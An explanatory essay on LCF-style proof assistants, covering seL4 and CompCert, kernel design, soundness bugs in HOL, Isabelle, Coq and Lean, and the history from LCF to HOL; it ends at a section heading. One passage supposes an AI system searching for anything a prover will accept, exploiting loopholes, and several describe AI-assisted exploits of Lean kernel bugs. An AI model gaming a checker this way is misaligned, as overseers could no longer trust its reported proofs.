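# LCF-style proof assistants as the basis for large software verifications

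## What is a proof assistant, and what were seL4 and CompCert?

A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, is a program in which a person builds a formal proof and the machine checks every step. Isabelle/HOL, HOL4, Lean and Coq (now called Rocq) are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and computer scientists use them to prove that software behaves correctly on every possible input. Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 descend from Edinburgh LCF, a prover of the 1970s, and share its main design idea, which is that only a small core, the prover kernel, can accept a theorem. A bug outside the kernel therefore cannot let a false theorem through. Provers with this design are called "LCF-style", a term that in a broad sense includes Coq, whose small kernel re-checks a stored proof.

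Two proofs from the 2000s about real software did much to establish the reputation of proof assistants. One is about seL4, the core of an operating system. The other is about CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a processor). A three-line function is enough to illustrate most of the ideas behind both proofs.

### Testing and proof

```
int middle(int low, int high) {
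    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

The function finds the position halfway between two positions in an array. Binary search, the standard way to look up a value in a sorted array, repeats this step to narrow down where the value could be. When a tester runs the function on chosen inputs, it returns 5 for 0 and 10, and 3 for 3 and 4. It will pass thousands of such tests despite having a bug. The function adds the two positions, but a signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2^31 − 1, a little over two billion. If the sum is larger than that, Java wraps it round to a negative number, and the program tries to read an array element at a negative position.

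*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes finding this bug in the binary search that Bloch had written for Java's standard library. The bug had been there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Triggering it takes an array of roughly a billion elements, which few people had. Testing every input was also impractical, because there are 2^62 pairs of non-negative 32-bit integers, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 146 years.

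A proof covers all the pairs at once. If 0 ≤ low ≤ high, then in the repaired version, `low + (high - low) / 2`, the difference high − low lies between 0 and high, so it fits into 32 bits. Half of it, rounded down, lies between 0 and high − low. Adding low gives a number between low and high, which also fits. The same argument fails at its first step for the original function, because low + high can exceed the limit.

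The bug was also in the textbook *Programming Pearls* for two decades, although its author, Jon Bentley, had tested the program and proved it correct. His proof assumed that the faulty line computes the average of two numbers. This is true for mathematical integers but not always for machine integers, so the proof was really about a slightly different program. Bloch concluded that a program must be tested even if it has been proved correct. A proof assistant removes some of this danger because every plus sign in it must refer to a specific kind of addition, though the user can still choose the wrong kind.

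### What a proof is about

The claim proved above, that the result lies between low and high whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, is a specification, meaning a formal statement of what a system should do. It is a weak specification because a function that always returned low would satisfy it. Binary search using that function would still give right answers, but very slowly. *VeriBase* (2026), a paper on theorem libraries for software verification, gives a standard example of a fuller specification, in which a sorting function must return an ordered permutation of its input. Both conditions are needed, because if the output only had to be ordered, a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification.

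Functional correctness is the property that an implementation always behaves as its specification requires. It is much stronger than the absence of crashes. A sorting function that returned its input unchanged would never crash, but it would not be functionally correct. As Klein notes in *Operating System Verification*, verification can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the right program.

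A large system usually has more than one description to relate. The seL4 team wrote three, and their scheduler (the part that decides which program runs next) shows how they differ. In the most abstract description, the scheduler picks any thread (one strand of a program's execution) that is ready to run, or else an idle thread. In the second, it searches the queues of waiting threads from the highest priority downwards. The third is the C code, with its pointers and arrays. A refinement proof shows that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed one can do. Taking the first ready thread from the highest queue is one way of picking any ready thread, so the second description refines the first. Refinements can be chained, so if the C code refines the second description, it also refines the first.

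Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved such claims one step at a time in *seL4*. They defined a relation between detailed states and abstract states, then showed that whenever two states are related and the detailed system takes a step, the abstract system can take a matching step that leads to related states again. Because this holds at every step, no run of the detailed system, however long, can do anything the abstract description doesn't permit.

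These step-by-step arguments rely on invariants, which are properties of the system's state that every operation preserves. For example, the scheduler's queues may be doubly linked lists, in which each element points forward to the next one and back to the previous one. The invariant is that each back pointer leads to the right element. This is easy to state but hard to prove, because the proof has to cover the whole operating system kernel. Any stray write to memory, even in code unrelated to scheduling, could break the list. The code that inserts an element also breaks the invariant briefly, so the proof has to track where it fails and where it holds again.

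### What a proof looks like

The user of a proof assistant writes a proof script, the text that makes the machine construct the proof. Here is a complete one for Coq, proving that n + 0 = n for every natural number n:

```
Lemma add_zero : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [| n IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

This needs a proof because Coq defines addition by recursion on the left-hand number, which makes 0 + n = n immediate but not n + 0 = n. The commands between `Proof` and `Qed` are tactics, small programs that reduce a goal to simpler goals. `induction` splits the goal into the case of zero and the case of n + 1, where the claim is assumed to hold for n (an assumption named `IH`). In the first case, both sides compute to zero. In the second, `simpl` turns (n + 1) + 0 into (n + 0) + 1, and `rewrite IH` replaces n + 0 with n. People who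 give the size of a verification in "lines of proof" are counting text like this.

The induction step uses this principle: for every property P, if P holds of 0, and if P holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then P holds of every natural number. A logic that can express "for every property P" in a single formula is called higher-order. It can quantify over functions and predicates, whereas first-order logic quantifies only over individual things such as numbers. Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 are based on typed higher-order logic, and Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes Coq's logic as higher-order too.

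### Model checkers, solvers and proof assistants

Proof assistants are the most laborious of the tools that go beyond testing. A model checker, by contrast, works automatically. It searches all the states that a finite model of a system can reach, and either confirms a property or returns a counterexample, which is a run that ends in a violation. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) counted counterexamples among the method's great attractions, since most programs are wrong and engineers want to know where. The main problem is the number of states. An n-bit counter has 2^n states, so a single 32-bit variable can produce over four billion. Compact representations of sets of states let model checkers handle much larger systems of many kinds, but in the worst case this exponential growth is unavoidable.

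Diffblue's *CProver manual* has a worked example, again of binary search, for CBMC, a model checker for C. The array has 16 elements. CBMC cannot determine how often the loop may run, so the user supplies a bound of 6. CBMC then verifies that every array access stays within the array and that 6 is enough. This proves both properties for arrays of 16 elements, but when a loop has no useful bound, CBMC can only look for bugs. The check also doesn't cover whether the search gives the right result. The manual's function moves to the left half when the middle element is *smaller* than the target, which is correct only if the array is in descending order. On an array in ascending order, it would miss values that are there, and the bounds check would still pass.

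An SMT solver is an automatic tool that decides logical formulas mixed with arithmetic, arrays and similar theories. To prove a claim, the user asserts its negation and asks for a solution. If there is none, the claim holds. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a trick for computing the absolute value of a 32-bit integer without a branch. The user asks for an integer on which the trick and the ordinary definition disagree. The solver answers "unsat", meaning no such integer exists, so the trick is proved correct for all 2^32 inputs without a human proof. SMT solvers are more limited with general statements. The formulas are first-order, so one cannot directly assert that two functions are equal. A formula containing "for all" often puts the problem in a class that no algorithm can fully decide, and the solver may then answer "unknown".

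Program verifiers such as Dafny build on these solvers. They turn a program and its specification into a set of formulas and pass the formulas on. This is convenient, but it enlarges the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proved theorem to mean what it appears to mean. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, includes the observation that a proof in Dafny depends on a massive solver with a known history of bugs. It also attributes Dafny's high pass rates partly to the frequent use of unbounded integers, which is the idealization that caught Bentley out. (The abstract specification of seL4 mostly uses finite machine words instead.)

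A proof assistant has no built-in bound on the number of states or the length of an array, and its logic can express nearly any property one would want of a program. However, a person has to find the proof, with the machine's help. Klein saw this as a general trade-off between how much a logic can express and how far its proofs can be automated, and judged that mainly interactive tools could handle a full specification of an operating system kernel. The line between interactive and automatic tools is not sharp, because although CBMC passes its formulas to an automatic solver, proof assistants also contain a good deal of automation.

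### The two systems

seL4 is a microkernel. The kernel of an operating system is the part that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else. A microkernel keeps that part small by moving device drivers and file systems out of it. seL4 came to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, at a cost of about 20 person-years, that the C code refines the abstract specification. It follows that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it finishes, whatever the programs on top of it do. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the management of the processor's caches, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware were all correct. The list has since become shorter: according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic check of the compiled code has removed the compiler from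 it on some processor architectures. Student projects and work on a second processor type had uncovered 16 defects before the verification of the C code got going, and the verification uncovered 144 more. (The 16 came from ordinary use and not from a systematic test campaign, so this isn't a fair contest between testing and proof.) The project's account of the proofs on the website of seL4 lists no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, though people have found some in the unverified parts.

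CompCert is an optimizing compiler, which means that it improves code as well as translating it. Leroy wrote its verified part in Coq and proved it correct there. The version he described translated a large subset of C into assembly code for the PowerPC processor, through eight intermediate languages. He proved that if the compiler accepts a source program S and produces code C, and S runs with some observable behavior B that is not a crash or other undefined operation, then C also runs with behavior B. Here B includes whether the program stops and all its input and output. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this theorem, so usefulness is a separate matter, which Leroy left to testing. The proof did not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker. Leroy also had to trust the formal definitions of C and PowerPC assembly, the tools that turned the Coq text into a running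 program, and Coq itself. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Csmith, a program that generates test cases for compilers, exposed 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert.

### Why the 2000s?

These ambitions were not new. A paper proof of a tiny compiler appeared in 1967 and a machine-checked one in 1972. Researchers at UCLA set out in the 1970s to verify an operating system kernel, but completed only a fifth of their proofs. In Klein's words, formal methods "held much promise in the 1970s but failed to deliver". Thirty years later, seL4 and CompCert succeeded within a few years of each other.

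Better tools may be one reason verifications of this size became possible. When CompCert won an award in 2016 for its lasting influence, the citation credited it with showing that theorem-proving technology was "mature enough" for realistic systems. Leroy called the tools far from perfect but good enough. Another possible reason is better mathematical accounts of what a C program means, of computer memory and of how to reason about both. Design may also have helped, since the seL4 team shaped their kernel so that they could verify it, and Leroy rewrote textbook compiler algorithms in a style that suits Coq. Faster computers with more memory may have made it practical to check proofs this large. It may also have mattered that enough researchers knew how to use a proof assistant, and that funders were willing to pay them for years before they had a theorem to show.

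## How does a small kernel make a long proof trustworthy?

The proof script for seL4 came to about 200,000 lines, more than any reviewer will read with care. The formal proof behind it is longer because it goes down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that computers do this checking because there are so many steps. But Isabelle, the prover used for seL4, is also a large program, and large programs have bugs. In an LCF-style prover, most of those bugs cannot make it accept a false statement as a theorem. The design goes back to two practical problems that Robin Milner ran into at Stanford in the early 1970s.

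Stanford LCF, built by Milner and his colleagues, stored every proof as a data structure, and large proofs filled the computer's memory. Its set of proof commands was also fixed, so users could add one only by changing the prover itself. Gordon, who helped build its successor, Edinburgh LCF, describes in *From LCF to HOL* how Milner dealt with both problems. To save memory, the new prover carried out each step of a proof but kept only the resulting theorem. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the start of a proof to make room for the end. Without the stored proof, the prover needs another way to distinguish a theorem from a formula that somebody has merely labelled as one.

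### Theorems as a protected type

Milner used an abstract type, a feature of ML, the programming language he and his assistants designed for this prover. An abstract type hides how its values are stored, and the rest of the program can use them only through a fixed list of functions. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) gives the example of a dictionary. A program can insert, update and delete entries but can't reach the tree that holds them.

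Milner made theorems an abstract type, `thm`. The only functions that create a value of this type are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. ML's type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects any attempt to make a `thm` in another way. Here is part of the prover kernel of HOL Light, a small relative of HOL4 in OCaml, a descendant of ML (the sign ⊢ means "it is provable that"):

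```
type thm                           (* contents hidden *)
val REFL    : term -> thm          (* from t:  ⊢ t = t *)
val MK_COMB : thm * thm -> thm     (* from ⊢ f = g and ⊢ x = y:  ⊢ f x = g y *)
val EQ_MP   : thm -> thm -> thm    (* from ⊢ p = q and ⊢ p:  ⊢ q *)
val concl   : thm -> term          (* reads a theorem's statement *)
```

The three rules are reflexivity, congruence (equal functions applied to equal arguments give equal results) and equality modus ponens (if two statements are equal and the first is provable, so is the second). The last function, `concl`, lets any program read a theorem but not alter it.

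This also solved the problem of the fixed commands, because users could write new ones as ordinary ML programs that call the kernel's functions. Konrad Slind, who wrote a later version of HOL, joked that "the user controls the means of (theorem) production" (quoted in Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*).

### A derivation from three rules

HOL Light's kernel has no rule for swapping the sides of an equation. To get from ⊢ s = t to ⊢ t = s, a program has to combine the three rules above. The derivation uses the fact that equality is a function in this logic. The formula s = t is shorthand for (=) s t, which means the function (=) applied first to s and then to t.

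```
1.  ⊢ s = t                    given
2.  ⊢ (=) = (=)                REFL
3.  ⊢ (=) s = (=) t            MK_COMB on 2 and 1
4.  ⊢ s = s                    REFL
5.  ⊢ (s = s) = (t = s)        MK_COMB on 3 and 4
6.  ⊢ t = s                    EQ_MP on 5 and 4
```

Line 3 states that "equals s" and "equals t" are the same function. Line 5 applies both to s, so the statements s = s and t = s have the same truth value. The first is provable, and therefore so is the second. As a program, the derivation looks like this:

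```
let SYM th =
  let s, t = dest_eq (concl th) in        (* the two sides *)
  let eq = rator (rator (concl th)) in    (* the function (=) *)
  let s_eq_s = REFL s in
  EQ_MP (MK_COMB (MK_COMB (REFL eq, th), s_eq_s)) s_eq_s
```

`SYM` lies outside the kernel, and any user could have written it. Suppose its author had typed `REFL t` instead of `REFL s`. Line 4 would become ⊢ t = t, and line 5 would become ⊢ (s = t) = (t = t). `EQ_MP` would then need ⊢ s = t as its second input but would get ⊢ t = t, so the kernel would detect the mismatch and stop with an error. If the author had also passed the original theorem to `EQ_MP` by mistake, the result would be ⊢ t = t, which is true but useless. To return ⊢ 0 = 1, a dishonest author would have to add it as a new axiom, and the kernel records every axiom it accepts.

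A user program that adds no axioms cannot produce a false theorem, however long the program is. The proof is by induction on the number of calls to the kernel. The axioms are true, and each rule returns a true theorem when given true theorems. So if every theorem is true after n calls, every theorem is true after n + 1.

This argument assumes that the kernel's code is right and that the programming language enforces its types. OCaml's `Obj.magic` function lets a program treat a value of one type as a value of another, so someone could use it to forge a theorem, though hardly by accident. HOL Light's kernel has ten inference rules, three axioms and two rules for making definitions, in about 400 lines of code. A competent programmer can read it in a day. The whole HOL Light distribution, including its libraries of proofs, took up 84 megabytes in 2019.

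The LCF design makes automation harder to write. To replace 2 + 3 with 5, a simplifier has to return the theorem ⊢ 2 + 3 = 5, and the kernel has to carry out the steps that prove it.

### Why a wrong tactic fails

Most users work backwards from a goal, using tactics. In Edinburgh LCF a tactic is a function that takes a goal and returns two things: a list of subgoals, and a justification function that turns theorems proving the subgoals into a theorem proving the goal. A simplified tactic for goals of the form "A and B", which logicians write A ∧ B, is only a few lines long:

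```
let CONJ_TAC (assumptions, goal) =
  let a, b = dest_conj goal in
  ( [ (assumptions, a); (assumptions, b) ],
    function [th_a; th_b] -> CONJ th_a th_b )
```

The rule `CONJ` derives ⊢ A ∧ B from ⊢ A and ⊢ B. Given the goal 2 + 2 = 4 ∧ 3 < 5, the tactic returns the subgoals 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 < 5. The prover has not proved anything yet. When the user has proved both subgoals, the prover passes the two theorems to the justification function, which calls `CONJ` and returns ⊢ 2 + 2 = 4 ∧ 3 < 5.

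Suppose the tactic's author forgets about B. The tactic returns only the subgoal A, and its justification function is `function [th_a] -> CONJ th_a th_a`. A user applies it to 2 + 2 = 4 ∧ 0 = 1, proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and seems done. The prover then runs the justification function, gets ⊢ 2 + 2 = 4 ∧ 2 + 2 = 4, and reports an error because this isn't the goal. To return the false statement, the function would need the theorem ⊢ 0 = 1, which can't be derived from the rules of the logic. As Paulson (2012) notes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, an invalid tactic wastes the user's time but doesn't violate soundness, the property that a prover never proves anything false.

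Isabelle avoids even that waste by treating the state of an unfinished proof as a theorem. The initial state is the theorem that the goal implies itself. After a tactic splits the goal A ∧ B, the state is the theorem that A and B together imply A ∧ B. Each tactic derives a new theorem of this kind from the old one, so the justification is complete at every step, and there is no justification function that could be wrong at the end.

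### Coq keeps the proof, and PVS had no such kernel

Coq does store proofs. In its logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a proof that p implies p is a function that takes a proof of p and returns it, which Coq writes as `fun H : p => H`. Checking a proof therefore means type-checking a program. The tactics in the earlier proof that n + 0 = n build such a program, called a proof term. It applies the induction principle to smaller terms, one for each case. At the command `Qed`, the kernel checks the finished term against the statement. Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents* describes this as the final verification of what the tactics produced. If a faulty tactic produces a bad term, the kernel will reject it.

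Storing proofs lets a second, unrelated program check them again. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the second program can be small. Klein thought that small independent checkers had made the correctness of formal proofs "essentially a solved problem", and noted that developers had extended Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light to produce proof terms as well. But proof terms take up a lot of memory, which was Milner's original complaint. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, likens them to a spare car towed everywhere in case the first breaks down.

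PVS, a prover from the research institute SRI International, had no small kernel. Its strength was its built-in decision procedures, which could prove many routine goals with a single command. PVS did not re-derive their results from basic rules, so a bug in any of them could produce a false theorem, and in the 1990s users did report proofs of true = false. Griffioen and Huisman, in *A Comparison of PVS and Isabelle/HOL*, wanted a prover to have a small kernel with available code so that users could convince themselves that the tool was sound. The source code of PVS was not freely available at the time.

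Klein gives a reasonable defense of tools like PVS. Most bugs in a prover merely stop the user from proving something true. When a bug does let a false theorem through, the user usually notices, because hard properties suddenly become easy to prove. Klein knew of no catastrophic software failure traced to an error in a proof tool. But he pointed out that this defense assumes a benign user, one who avoids or reports a loophole rather than exploiting it. That assumption doesn't hold for an AI system that searches for anything the prover will accept.

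### Bugs in the kernels themselves

Even a small kernel can have bugs, as the first HOL system did in its rule for definitions. The rule let a user introduce a new constant c by an equation c = t. According to Gordon, it seemed obviously correct until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that it could make the logic inconsistent. Let t be the statement "any two things of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type. This is true if α has only one element and false if α is the type of truth values. But c is a truth value whose type doesn't mention α, so it is the same c in both cases. The definition therefore proves c equal to both true and false. The rule was fixed by requiring every type variable in t to appear in the type of c too. Andrew Pitts then proved on paper that the definition rules could not introduce a contradiction.

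Isabelle/HOL had a similar problem for longer. It lets users declare a constant first and define it later, with different definitions for different types (overloading). In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed how such definitions could be circular. For example, a user could declare a truth value c, define a type T whose elements are true and c, and then define c as the statement "T has two different elements". If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle already checked for circular definitions among constants, but it missed this one because the circle passes through a type. The developers later extended the check to types.

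Coq's kernel is much larger than HOL Light's because its logic has recursive data types and recursive functions built in. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues estimated in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug per year in Coq's kernel. In one case, a fast evaluator inside the kernel confused the alternatives of a data type that had hundreds of them.

Lean's kernel also checks stored proof terms, and in the summer of 2026 people began to find flaws in it with AI's help. Patrick Hulin found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a malicious program could exploit this flaw only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat.

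A more serious bug emerged a few days later. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.) Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report. Lean's creator explains the error in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it built an auxiliary type and could lose a parameter before checking it. A badly typed term could therefore go undetected there. Lean's normal front end would have caught the term, but a program could send the declaration directly to the kernel. The release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in The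 Lean Language Reference (2026) warned that the exploit also worked against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, also accepted the disproof, because it had a bug, unrelated to the kernel's, that let the hidden term through. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, although he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

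Paulson took the episode as evidence against stored proofs, since the independent checker, nanoda, had failed too. De Moura replied in effect that the disproof needed two different bugs in two programs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Kumar had used a week-old version. That is a fair defence of independent checking, but Paulson's other point is harder to answer. He argued that logics with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. In HOL, recursive data types come from an ordinary ML program by Tom Melham, which reduces each one to primitive definitions and proves its induction principle. If that program has a bug, it fails like any other user code. Harrison and colleagues had called building such definitions into the logic intricate and error-prone, and the Collatz bug was in that part of Lean. Still, HOL and Isabelle had their own problems in the part where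 users introduce new constants and types. The contradictions in the three provers did not come from basic rules like `EQ_MP`.

### Provers verified in provers

If everything depends on a small program, the natural next step is to prove that program correct. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, did this for most of its kernel. Klein recalls him joking that verifying a prover in itself would be both impossible and useless. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency, and a prover's proof of its own correctness would be worthless anyway because an inconsistent prover can prove anything. Harrison got around Gödel's theorem by doing the proof in a slightly different logic from the one he verified.

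In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light. They proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. Candle runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler and no equivalent of `Obj.magic`. Users still have to trust, among other things, the processor, HOL4, and a set theory strong enough to give higher-order logic a meaning.

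MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) does something similar for Coq but assumes more. Its developers defined Coq's logic inside Coq, wrote a type checker, and proved it correct against that definition. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they couldn't also prove the logic consistent, so they took as an axiom that computation in it always terminates. The proof protects against programming errors in the checker but not against a flaw in the logic. The checker that Sozeau and colleagues described in 2020 also left out some features of the real kernel, such as its module system.

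By October 2026 Lean had four additional kernels, two of them written by AI. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude implemented the kernel con-leche and proved it consistent, "under heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner. Consistent here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, and the proof assumes that this set theory is itself consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's.

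The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. For such cases, Klein advised repeating the check in a different prover, because one accidental bug is unlikely to have the same effect in both.

### What a kernel cannot catch

A kernel guarantees that a formula follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to read the formula and check that it means what was intended. Klein thought most of the remaining risk lay in this step, and gave the example of two quantifiers in the wrong order. "For every x there is a y" looks similar to "there is an x such that for every y". If x is a user and y is a file the user may read, the first means that every user can read some file, and the second means that some user can read every file.

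In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the sum of the primes to equal the even number, the formula required the sum minus the even number to equal 0. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formula for 20 and every larger even number. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, because the formula was true, but it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture. An AI system can make this kind of error by accident when it translates ordinary mathematics into Lean, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show with several examples in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

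Extra axioms are easier to detect. Provers let users assume a statement without proof, which helps in an unfinished project but is dangerous if someone forgets the assumption. Isabelle can also accept results from trusted outside tools, called oracles, and tracks every theorem that depends on them. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug outside Lean's kernel that produced a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. In its article *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms shows three standard axioms and a fourth that represents trust in Lean's compiler. The fourth would have given anyone who ran the command a reason to be suspicious. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's large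 release of mathematics papers that October.

The text on the screen can mislead as well. In an email about Isabelle's soundness, Schmalz observed that a user can configure the parser to read "False" as "True". The user could then type "False" as a goal and prove it, although the kernel would only have proved True. Few people would do this by mistake, but ordinary notation can also be ambiguous. A plus sign looks the same for every kind of addition, so a reader has to make the prover display the types to see which one is meant.

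## How did LCF lead to HOL4, Isabelle/HOL and Coq?

LCF stands for "Logic for Computable Functions", a logic that Dana Scott devised in 1969 for reasoning about programs. Hardly anyone uses the logic today, but the design of the LCF prover and much of its code survived because people who wanted to reason about other things took the program and replaced the logic.

### Scott's logic and the first provers

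Scott's logic covers recursive functions, including those that never return a result. For example, a program defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1 runs forever. Read as an equation between numbers, the definition is contradictory, since subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1. Scott avoided the contradiction by adding an extra value, ⊥ ("undefined"), to every type. The equation then has a solution in which f(n) is ⊥ for every n, because ⊥ + 1 is also ⊥. The drawback is that familiar laws need extra conditions. For example, x − x = 0 holds only if x is defined, so using this law requires a proof that x is defined.

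Robin Milner came to this logic after being disappointed by automatic proof. In Swansea he had written a program that searched for proofs by itself, and in an interview quoted by Harrison and colleagues he recalled being "shattered with the difficulty" of doing anything interesting that way. He decided he would rather help a person find the proof. At Stanford he built the first LCF with Whitfield Diffie, Richard Weyhrauch and Malcolm Newey, and finished it in 1972. The user split a goal into subgoals, and a simplifier dealt with the easy ones.

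Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and announced the successor, Edinburgh LCF, in 1975. It had ML and the protected type of theorems but few conveniences. Its logic had "and", "implies" and "for all", but not "or" or "there exists". Users kept track of their subgoals by hand, under names like `g_2_1_3`. As an example of what the system could do in 1982, Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) describes Avra Cohn and Milner's proof that a parsing algorithm was correct, which consisted of one induction followed by some simplification.

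### Tapes in the post

Paulson came to Cambridge in February 1982 to work on LCF. He wanted to add the missing connectives, but he and Gérard Huet of the French research institute Inria ended up changing most of the system. In *Memories*, Paulson (2022) describes how they took turns with the source code, a month at a time, and posted magnetic tapes to each other. His whole department shared one computer with 4 megabytes of memory.

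Edinburgh LCF had interpreted ML programs line by line. The new version compiled them, which according to Gordon made them about twenty times faster. Since every tactic is an ML program, this sped up every proof. Paulson also wrote a package that kept track of subgoals, and he rebuilt the simplifier as an ordinary program that had to call the inference rules. In Edinburgh LCF, the simplifier had been a built-in primitive, so users had to trust it.

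He tested Cambridge LCF by proving the correctness of unification, an algorithm that finds values for variables to make two expressions identical. The proof needed 36 inductions. But when he finished the system in 1985, it had no negative numbers or decimal notation, so users could not write 2 + 2 = 4. He recalls that other computer scientists regarded the field as a joke.

Cambridge LCF never caught on because interest in Scott's logic had faded. But Gordon used its code for HOL, Huet used it for early experiments that led to Coq, and a group at Cornell University used it for a prover called Nuprl.

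### Gordon's circuits

Gordon wanted to verify hardware, so he first invented a notation for circuits and added its central law to Cambridge LCF as an axiom. He verified a toy microprocessor this way. Then Ben Moszkowski, a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge, showed him how to express the notation in ordinary logic, where the law could be proved instead of assumed.

In the approach Gordon settled on, a signal is a function from time to values, and a device is a relation between its input and output signals. For example, a register passes on its input one clock tick later. Two registers in a row, joined by a wire w, make a longer delay:

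```
Reg(i, o)      means   for every t,  o(t + 1) = i(t)
Delay2(i, o)   means   there is a w such that Reg(i, w) and Reg(w, o)
```

The proof that the second circuit delays its input by two ticks takes one line: o(t + 2) = w(t + 1) = i(t). But w is a function, so "there is a w" quantifies over functions, which requires higher-order logic. Keith Hanna had already chosen higher-order logic for his hardware prover.

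Gordon didn't need ⊥ to model circuits like these, so he dropped it and treated types as ordinary sets. He kept LCF's syntax and as much of its code as possible. Some of HOL's basic rules are there only because LCF already had fast code for them, and he admitted that this left the logic with "a rather ad hoc formal basis".

HOL initially lacked a useful feature of Paulson's LCF simplifier, which could use equations that hold only under a condition, such as x / x = 1 if x ≠ 0. To simplify (n + 1) / (n + 1), it first proved that n + 1 ≠ 0 and then replaced the fraction with 1. Gordon never got this code to work in HOL. He told himself that it wouldn't matter, because most of the conditions in LCF were about values being defined, and HOL had no undefined values. He later concluded that the feature would have saved many people a lot of tedious work. Users wrote add-ons to replace it, but the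 core system didn't include it until the 1990s, when it got a new simplifier by Donald Syme that borrowed ideas from Isabelle.

HOL became stable around 1988, and Gordon's group released it as HOL88. By 1991 more than 80 projects around the world were using HOL. Much of its code was still obscure Lisp, some of it probably written by Milner in the 1970s. Konrad Slind, at the University of Calgary, rewrote the system in Standard ML, the new common version of ML, and released it as HOL90. Its successors were hol98 and then HOL4. The British computer company ICL built its own version, ProofPower, mainly for security work, and John Harrison redesigned HOL with a simpler set of axioms to create HOL Light.

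### From a few gates to real analysis

In the early 1980s, verifying a circuit with a few registers and gates counted as a significant result. By the end of the decade, HOL users were verifying simple microprocessors and network hardware. By the mid-1990s they were working on pipelines, in which a processor starts one instruction before finishing the last. They had also moved beyond hardware to programs, algorithms and programming languages. Gordon credits this mostly to Tom Melham's tool for defining recursive data types, which made it much easier to describe a programming language inside HOL.

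Software verification lagged behind in these years. Gordon's explanation, as Paulson remembers it, was that hardware was simply easier.

Arithmetic was also slow to arrive. The 1985 prover couldn't express 2 + 2 = 4. In 1994 a flaw in floating-point division forced Intel to recall its Pentium processor, which cost the company nearly half a billion dollars. Harrison, then a student of Gordon's, wrote his doctorate on verifying floating-point arithmetic, and for that he needed the real numbers. His 1996 thesis constructed them in HOL, together with limits, derivatives, integrals and power series, and added proper numerals that HOL could calculate with. HOL then had enough analysis to verify actual floating-point algorithms.

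A decade later people were using the systems to verify commercial designs and prove famous theorems. Gordon and Anthony Fox used HOL to prove that the design of the ARM6 processor implements its instruction set, which Graham Birtwistle's group at Leeds had specified. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four colour theorem in Coq, and Jeremy Avigad proved the prime number theorem in Isabelle. When Paulson arrived in 1982, he had mentioned the prime number theorem to Gordon as a distant dream.

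### One prover for many logics

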